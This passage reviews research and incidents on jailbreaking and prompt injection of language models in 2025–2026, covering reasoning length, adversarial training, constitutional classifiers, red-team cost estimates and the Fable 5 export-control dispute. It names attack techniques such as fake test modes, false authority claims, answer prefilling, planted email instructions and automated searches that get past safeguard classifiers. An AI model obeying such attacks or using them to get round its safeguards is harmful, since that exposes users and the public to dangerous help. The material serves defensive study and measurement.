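Their explanation applies the formula for repeated jailbreak attempts to tokens. If each token has a 0.01% chance of revealing harmful information, the chance of a leak is about 1% within 100 tokens and 80% within 16,000. The chance per token probably isn't constant in practice, since a model is less likely to work out harmful details once its reasoning has reached a refusal.

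How much a leak matters depends on the attack. A secret key is compromised as soon as an attacker can read it in the reasoning, and harmful instructions are just as useful there as in the answer. An attacker who injects instructions usually cares only about the model's final action, so the steep fall for prompt injection is less worrying than it looks.

Hiding the reasoning protects only partially. In a public contest, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Models can also use tools while they reason, so a bad intermediate step can have consequences before the model gives a final answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call outside programs during their reasoning. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning avoided all unsafe calls with 100 tokens of reasoning, but only about 87% of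 them with 8,000 tokens. These models had no built-in ability to use tools, so the results are only preliminary evidence about commercial agents.

Researchers also began to design jailbreaks that target models' reasoning. Wu and colleagues cite one from February 2025 that hijacks a model's reasoning about safety. Its targets included OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. A chain of thought gives the model a chance to notice an attack, but attackers can also manipulate it.

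### What later measurements found

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) compared 34 models in ten kinds of AI agent, using a test built from 194,331 attacks that people had written in an online game. Better reasoning improved security, but model size did not correlate with security. This supports reasoning over size as a remedy, though only against a fixed set of attacks.

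The evidence on refusals is less encouraging. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. A simple classifier using a model's activations at the first token of its reasoning was 76% to 88% accurate at predicting whether the model would eventually refuse, compared with 50% for guessing. After the first fifth of the reasoning, different continuations almost always led to the same decision.

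An early decision can be right, since some requests are obviously harmful. Ri and colleagues therefore compared each model's decisions with reasoning switched on and off. Between 70% and 97% of decisions stayed the same, depending on the model and the type of request. Where decisions changed, three models became more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, refused more of both, so no model improved on both types.

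Training these models to reason about safety didn't reliably help either. One method, similar to deliberative alignment but on a smaller scale, used 1,000 examples of reasoning based on safety policies.

| | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% |
| after training | 41.0% | 45.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| after training | 71.7% | 14.8% |

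The same training made one model much more cautious and the other much less. OpenAI had reported improvements on both measures for o1, but o1 had also been trained with reinforcement learning. Ri and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult requests, because their models had nearly perfect scores on the standard tests. Their results show that reasoning doesn't automatically improve refusals, but larger models with better training may use it more effectively.

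*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026) tested prompt injection against 19 models acting as agents, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Attack success ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. Models that took more steps to finish their ordinary tasks tended to be more vulnerable ($r\approx0.50$). But for any given model, longer tasks were no riskier ($r\approx0$), so the pattern across models may come from other differences between them, not from each step being another chance to fail.

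Reasoning can also make a successful jailbreak more useful to an attacker. Some jailbreaks are so elaborate that the model answers less competently, which limits what the attacker gains. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models. The small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost only 7.7%. The two models differ in much more than reasoning, but an attacker who jailbreaks the stronger one gets more capable help.

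### Adversarial training can make reasoning more useful

More reasoning had helped o1 less with images than with text. Raising reasoning to the highest level tested reduced the success rate of attacks on a set of altered photographs only from 46% to 39%. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) proposed the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) as an explanation. It predicts that extra inference compute helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. Adversarial training increases this resemblance, so it should make reasoning more effective.

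The researchers tested three models that answer questions about images: one with no adversarial training, one with light training and one with heavy training. An attacker with access to the weights tried to make each model name the wrong shape, colour or texture, and could change each colour value in the image by up to 64 on a scale of 255. As a crude way to add inference compute, the researchers added a correct description of the object to the prompt, told the model to trust it over the image, and repeated it up to five times.

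| Adversarial training | Attack steps needed, no added text | Attack steps needed, sentence repeated five times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The added sentence helped the most robust model most, which is consistent with the hypothesis. When the attacker could change colour values by at most 16, it also helped the lightly trained model, from 18.8 steps to 27.2. But the sentence gave the model the right answer, so this experiment mainly tested whether the model could follow an instruction while under attack.

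A second experiment used actual reasoning. The models classified 200 photographs and their attacked versions, with and without describing the image first.

| Model | Adversarial training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |
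| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | None | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | None | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% |

The two largest models chose from 1,000 labels instead of 30, so their accuracy isn't directly comparable with the others'. The more important measure is how much each model gained from reasoning. Models with adversarial training gained about as much on attacked images as on ordinary ones, but models without it gained less on attacked images, even when they were very large. This evidence is suggestive, not decisive, because the difference between LLaVA's gain of 6.5 points and FARE-LLaVA's 9.5 is only six photographs.

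The closest test to o1 used InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model. McDonald and colleagues found that thousands of tokens of reasoning made the model significantly more robust only after they had adversarially trained the part that processes images. If the model misreads the input, further reasoning starts from the wrong facts. On one attacked photograph of a weevil, the original model's reasoning mentioned the insect's distinctive snout four times and concluded that it was absent, which led to a wrong answer. The trained model's reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times, and its answer was correct.

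More adversarial training didn't always make reasoning more useful. Some training settings put so much weight on attacked images that accuracy on ordinary ones fell, and reasoning helped less in those cases. The researchers suspected that the adversarial training had already produced most of the available gain.

These experiments all used attacks on images, so they don't show that adversarial training and reasoning reinforce each other against written jailbreaks. A similar effect is plausible for text, though, because a model that doesn't recognise a disguised request can't apply the right rule, however long it reasons.

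### Who pays for the extra reasoning

A developer pays for adversarial training once per model, but someone has to pay for reasoning on every query. To compare them, suppose a model has $N$ parameters and its developer pretrained it on $D$ tokens, which takes about $6ND$ FLOPs. If adversarial training uses a fraction $f$ of that compute, it takes $6fND$. Generating $L$ extra tokens of reasoning takes about $2NL$ FLOPs per query. The two totals are equal after

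$$Q=\frac{6fND}{2NL}=\frac{3fD}{L}$$

queries. The size of the model cancels out, because it raises both costs equally.

If a model is pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, adversarial training uses 0.1% of pretraining compute, and each query uses 2,000 extra reasoning tokens, then the extra reasoning will have used as much compute as the adversarial training after 15 million queries.

| Queries per day | Time until reasoning has used as much compute |
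|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 4 years |
| 1 million | 15 days |
| 100 million | 3.6 hours |

The 0.1% figure is the least certain assumption. Howe and colleagues' spam classifiers needed between about 0.03% and 0.3%, but a chat model facing many kinds of attack may need far more. At 10%, a service with 100 million queries a day would still reach the break-even point in 15 days. Reasoning also takes more GPU time than the FLOP count alone would indicate, because GPUs usually generate text less efficiently than they train on it. On the other hand, the developer may have to repeat adversarial training when new attacks appear.

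Extra reasoning can be cheaper than training for a small service, especially one that uses someone else's model and can't retrain it. A large service has more reason to invest in training. If the RICH hypothesis holds for text, some adversarial training could also make each token of reasoning more valuable, so the two shouldn't be treated as alternatives. McDonald and colleagues trained InternVL on a single machine with four GPUs.

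Reasoning improves ordinary answers too, so only the reasoning beyond what a task already needs counts as compute spent on safety. Zaremba and colleagues suggested using more reasoning when the stakes are high. If only 1% of queries received the extra 2,000 tokens, the break-even point in the example would rise from 15 million queries to 1.5 billion. The developer would then need a reliable way to identify those queries, and attackers would try to keep their requests from being selected.

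## How deployed models were hardened and what it cost to break them, 2025 to 2026

By 2025 the leading developers were using larger models, adversarial training and longer reasoning together, and some added separate classifiers that could block a conversation. People testing these products from outside usually see only the combined result, so it is hard to say which measure is responsible for it.

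### Adversarial training in production

Two of the fullest public accounts of adversarial training on commercial models concern prompt injection, not jailbreaks. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind described an automated red team that attacked successive versions of Gemini. The model could read a user's email and call other programs, and the red team planted text in an email to make Gemini send out private information. The red team improved the wording of its attacks based on Gemini's responses to earlier attempts.

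Google then fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on attacks like these to do the user's task and ignore the planted instructions. This made Gemini harder to hijack, but later that year Nasr and colleagues' search still broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in every prompt injection scenario they tried. A model that follows instructions better may also follow planted ones better, and Google warned that more capable models aren't necessarily more secure.

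In December 2025 OpenAI described a similar loop for the agent in its Atlas web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. The attacker drafted text to plant for the agent, tested it in a simulation of how the agent would reason and act, and revised it before settling on an attack. When the attacker found a new kind of attack, OpenAI trained the agent against it. OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams aimed at people and didn't expect to ever solve it completely.

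Both companies used the min-max procedure from image classification, but with a better attacker. An attacker inside the company can also read the agent's hidden reasoning, which outsiders normally can't, so it may find weaknesses before they do.

The training procedure carries over to jailbreaks more easily than its results do. An agent facing prompt injection can follow the fairly clear rule of taking orders from the user and not from a web page. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so that rule isn't enough for the model to decide whether to refuse a request.

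### Capability and robustness in a public competition

In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a month-long contest to make AI agents misbehave. Of the 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, 62,000 succeeded, or about one in 29 (Gray Swan, 2025). The targets were 44 harmful behaviours, and participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

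*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the competition, reported little correlation between a model's robustness and its size, capability or inference-time compute. Davies, whose AISI team helped run the competition, plotted its results against scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Models with higher GPQA scores were slightly more robust, but the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$).

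Davies credited the improvement to companies' deliberate investment in extra training and especially in separate classifiers. He said people had once expected smarter models to understand their situation well enough to stop giving harmful answers, but he hadn't seen evidence that this was the main cause.

### How safeguard classifiers work

A safeguard classifier reads a chat model's inputs or outputs and can block the response. Anthropic published the best-known design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The developers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. It might permit questions about household chemicals and forbid those about making nerve agents. A language model then generates many examples of each kind, including versions disguised with known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic trained two classifiers on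 these examples. One screens inputs, and the other checks the answer as the chat model writes it and can stop it partway.

This is still adversarial training, but it trains a filter instead of the chat model. The filter's task is much easier, since it only has to recognise a few forbidden subjects and doesn't have to stay good at conversation. When a new attack appears, a developer can also retrain the filter without changing the main model.

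Red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and none found a universal jailbreak that got answers to most of the test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. But that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version raised refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and inference compute by 23.7%. In a public challenge in February 2025, four participants got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

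The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), judges each answer together with the question. This helps against attacks that make an answer look harmless when read alone. Running such a classifier on everything takes a lot of compute, so Anthropic put a cheaper check in front of it. If the cheap check adds a fraction $c_1$ to the model's compute, the full one adds $c_2$, and the cheap one passes on a share $q$ of conversations, the total overhead is

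$$c_1+q\,c_2$$

If a light check adds 0.5% to the compute for every conversation, and a full check adds 25% but is needed for only 4% of them, the total overhead is 1.5% instead of 25%. Anthropic's actual system used 40 times less compute than running a full classifier on every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of production traffic. In 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's.

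These percentages matter at scale. On a service with 100 million requests a day, 0.38% is 380,000 refusals and 0.05% is 50,000.

Part of the saving came from probes, which are very small classifiers that read the chat model's internal activations. Probes also partly answer the worry in *Jailbroken* that a safeguard must be as capable as the model it protects, because a probe doesn't have to decode a disguised message if the model has already decoded it. The *AI Security Leaderboard* makes a similar argument for why such monitors can be harder to evade than filters that read only text. A more capable model could therefore improve its own safeguard, but only if the developer builds the probe.

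### How many hours experts needed

Davies's team measured how these investments changed the time experts needed to break a model. The rise from ten minutes to seven hours in six months comes from comparing two models, and the team broke the ten-minute one with a public attack it already knew. Other comparisons are more useful for finding what caused the rise.

| What differed | Easier to break | Harder to break |
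|---|---|---|
| Subject of the request, same model | Other harmful topics: about 10 minutes | Biological misuse: about 5 hours |
| Developer, latest models | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The first row is some of the best evidence in the debate about scale. The same model, with the same weights, was 30 times harder to break on biology than on other subjects, so its size and general intelligence can't explain the difference. The likely reason is that the company had concentrated its defences on a narrow range of biological requests.

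The time needed to break a model depends on who is attacking and what they have learned from earlier models. The team that recorded these times kept developing more sophisticated attacks, so a model that took as many hours to break in 2026 as another did in 2024 may be better defended. Readers also can't tell how much the times would differ for another team.

### What FAR.AI paid for a universal jailbreak

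FAR.AI's July 2026 test used the same attacks on every model and measured the effort of breaking them in dollars. The researchers collected 67 building blocks, such as fictional framings, false claims of authority, encodings and scripted follow-up questions. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500 from combinations that tend to work in practice.

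The researchers used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They first tested each attack on eight requests per area. If it worked on at least half, they tested it on 24 more, and if it passed that round, on all 72. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in an area.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
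|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |
| Estimated cost of a first one in the cheapest area | $102 | $307 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%.

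The $58 average is total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, including near-copies. The $102 figure estimates the cost for an attacker who needs only one, and it discounts near-copies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a lower average of $24 for Grok in the cyber area, but an estimate of $206 for the first jailbreak there. Both measures cover fees for using the model and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

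The automated judge probably made all the models look somewhat more resistant to jailbreaks than they were. People checked 600 responses and found that the judge had missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those error rates were the same for every attack, an attack would need to succeed about 98% of the time to score 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of successes, so even an attack that always worked would score only about 67%. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because ten expert attacks on the earlier Grok 4.3 passed the biology threshold. Still, the judge's misses make the absence of universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro weaker evidence of robustness than it appears.

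This problem matters less for the strongest models. Of the 600 responses, 200 came from earlier Claude and GPT models, and after a second review, human reviewers counted no successful jailbreaks among those 200.

### What the $14,200 floor means

If a share $p$ of all possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random ones would miss them all with probability $(1-p)^{1000}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%. FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of the combinations work, so a random search would have to test at least 330 or so on average to find one. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each combination gives a minimum price for the search.

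The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, though, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The test therefore doesn't rule out a very large number of universal jailbreaks that are hard to find at random. An attacker who knows which combinations to try could pay much less than the floor.

The exact dollar figure is also somewhat doubtful. FAR.AI reports the same $14,200 floor for every model and area in which it found nothing, although the models are priced differently. The floor is also the same whether or not the attacker screens each candidate on a few requests before paying for a full test. Such screening cut the typical cost on Gemini 3.1 Pro from $3,300 to $393. By FAR.AI's own formula, it should also lower the floor, perhaps to well under $14,200, because nearly every candidate would fail the cheap test.

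FAR.AI also left out every attack that adapts to its target, and even the follow-up questions in the attacks it ran were fixed in advance. The researchers said adaptive searches are especially effective against the most robust models, but running one for each attack and request would have been too expensive. Nasr and colleagues had already shown how much a static test can overstate a defence's strength.

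Davies and colleagues at AISI developed one of the excluded methods, an automated search described in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026). The only feedback it needs is whether a classifier blocked each attempt. It produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and got past the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5. The search triggers many blocks, so a company that watches for suspicious accounts has a chance to stop it.

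There is direct evidence that the two unbroken models could be broken. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. AISI had also made progress toward jailbreaking Fable 5 before FAR.AI tested it.

### The Fable 5 export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled its safeguards staff in the month before the launch.

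SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes Davies as writing that his team at AISI needed only "a few hours of access" to get malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of a task in which the model used tools. Davies called this substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak.

A different report, from researchers at Amazon, described how they had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The report led the US government to impose export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

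Willison (2026), in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, quoted security expert Kate Moussouris's account of the bypass. Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but agreed to fix the same code. The researchers then manually turned its output, in several steps, into scripts that tested the fixes. Moussouris argued that this was ordinary defensive work and that removing the ability would make the model worse at repairing software.

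Anthropic also found in its own tests that three less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration. But SiliconANGLE reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive had declined a government request to fix or withdraw Fable 5.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and users regained access the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sent blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do next.

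Anthropic said the new classifier raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. It had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. Vulnerable code and its repair are so closely related that a filter that catches every disguised request for vulnerable code will also block many requests for repairs.

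### How severe is a jailbreak?

Both sides agreed that someone had got past a safeguard. They disagreed about how much it mattered, and they had no common scale for settling it. Anthropic proposed one, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | A jailbreak scores higher if |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | It offers much more than existing tools, including weaker models |
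| Breadth | It works for many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | It needs little skill and few retries |
| Discoverability | Anyone can find it easily |

On this scale, the Amazon bypass would score low for capability gain because weaker models could do the same things, and fairly low for ease because it took manual work. The jailbreak AISI was developing looks more serious because it produced malicious answers and sometimes also worked on tasks with several steps.

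The first criterion is a sensible way to estimate the extra harm from one jailbreak, but every developer can point to some other model that would have given the same help. If the least protected capable model sets the standard, severity scores will fall across the industry whenever someone releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, even though the world has become more dangerous.

The criterion also leaves out what a minor bypass may reveal about the safeguard. If a simple rewording gets harmless material past a classifier, the same rewording might work for something worse. Anthropic answered that the safety margin exists to absorb such failures and that the reported technique had exposed none of the model's more dangerous abilities. That is a reasonable defence for the Amazon case, but to accept it in general, outsiders would need to know the most dangerous abilities each technique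 can expose, which requires follow-up work like AISI's.

### Large models that stayed easy to break

Size did not guarantee that the most capable open-weight models of 2026 would resist jailbreaks. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through its developer's service. The model refused every plain harmful request, but three simple attacks worked on 98% to 100% of requests in every area tested.

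| Attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretending the model is in a test mode | 15 minutes | 100% |
| Claiming special authority | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Supplying the start of the answer | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

Someone had written the first attack for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared it on social media. It worked unchanged on the new model, so the developer had released a better model without fixing a publicly known vulnerability. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

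Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is larger than almost any model whose size is public. Moonshot puts it in the 3-trillion-parameter class (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of plain harmful requests. When they started each of its answers with the same short text, it complied with up to 99.4%.

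The same class of attack had succeeded only 6.8% of the time on Sheshadri and colleagues' eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after latent adversarial training. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the requests and judges were different, but this model, though several hundred times smaller, seems to have resisted the attack far better because of that training.

Companies that run closed models can stop users from writing the start of an answer, but developers of open-weight models can't, because anyone can run the weights on their own hardware. They also can't prevent users from removing a classifier, or patch copies already downloaded. Davies's team found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

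Moonshot instead reduced the hacking ability of its K3.1 Pro model. An earlier joint US and British evaluation, published by the US standards agency NIST, had found that the safeguards on the previous model, Kimi K3, allowed it to help develop cyber exploits. On average, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated network attack, compared with step 28.5 for the best US models. Removing dangerous skills limits the harm from a jailbreak but doesn't make the model harder to jailbreak, and it also takes those skills away from defenders.

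### Scores in late 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives more recent results for closed models. It measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

At these rates, at least one of ten independent attempts would break GPT-6.2 Astra's biology safeguards about 25% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's about 47% of the time, though the figures could be much lower for the hardest requests.

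Gray Swan also ran a public contest in the second half of November. Of the 24 models, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with participants succeeding on 0.3% of attempts, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%. Both models were recent, so success rates still differed nearly 40-fold between developers long after the methods for closing the gap were public.

Even at the best-protected companies, more capable models could at first be easier to jailbreak. OpenAI said in its safety report on GPT-6.2 that it had seen "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and, to correct them, had adjusted what both models would refuse, according to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

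### Separating size, training and classifiers

For a model behind classifiers, an attack has to get past two obstacles:

$$P(\text{break})=P(\text{classifiers miss it})\times P(\text{model complies}\mid\text{classifiers miss it})$$

An outside tester can measure only the combined break rate of the classifiers and the model. A rate of 2.9% could mean that the classifiers miss 5% of attacks and the model complies with 58% of those, or that the classifiers miss 58% and the model complies with 5%. The first system depends almost entirely on its classifiers, while the second would remain fairly safe if someone bypassed them.

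Testers can tell these cases apart if the developer lets them switch the classifiers off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a rare example. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, asked the model to help evade the screening that companies use to catch dangerous DNA orders. With the biology classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this on October 30, and a week later OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused 100%.

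The versions with full safeguards had refused every request, so someone testing only the finished product would not have noticed that one layer was missing. The fix took days and didn't need a larger model. But the requests were plain, so SecureBio's result shows how training changed refusals but doesn't show how well the updated model would resist a jailbreak.

The evidence against size as the main cause of robustness is now fairly strong. Robustness differed 30-fold between subjects within one model, and a few fixed lines of text were enough to jailbreak a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. In FAR.AI's comparison of Grok 4.3 with its successor, Grok 4.5, universal biology jailbreaks fell from ten to none under expert guidance, but Grok 4.5 had as many or more in every other area. If greater capability improved robustness generally, the number should have fallen in those areas too.

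The separate effects of training and classifiers are harder to determine. The *AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the strength of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to more than a year of work on layered defences. The timing is consistent with this, since both companies had introduced such defences by mid-2025, but FAR.AI couldn't switch off any layer to measure its effect. It also ran most of the models at high reasoning levels, which usually makes them harder to jailbreak, so some of the resistance may come from reasoning.

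Anthropic could separate some of these effects with models it already has. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so running FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on both would show what the additional safeguards contribute at a fixed size. To measure the effect of size, a developer would have to give a small model and a large one the same safeguards and safety training. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol may be the nearest public equivalent. Astra is more capable and was broken slightly less often, but nobody outside OpenAI can say why without knowing the models' sizes and how their training differed.
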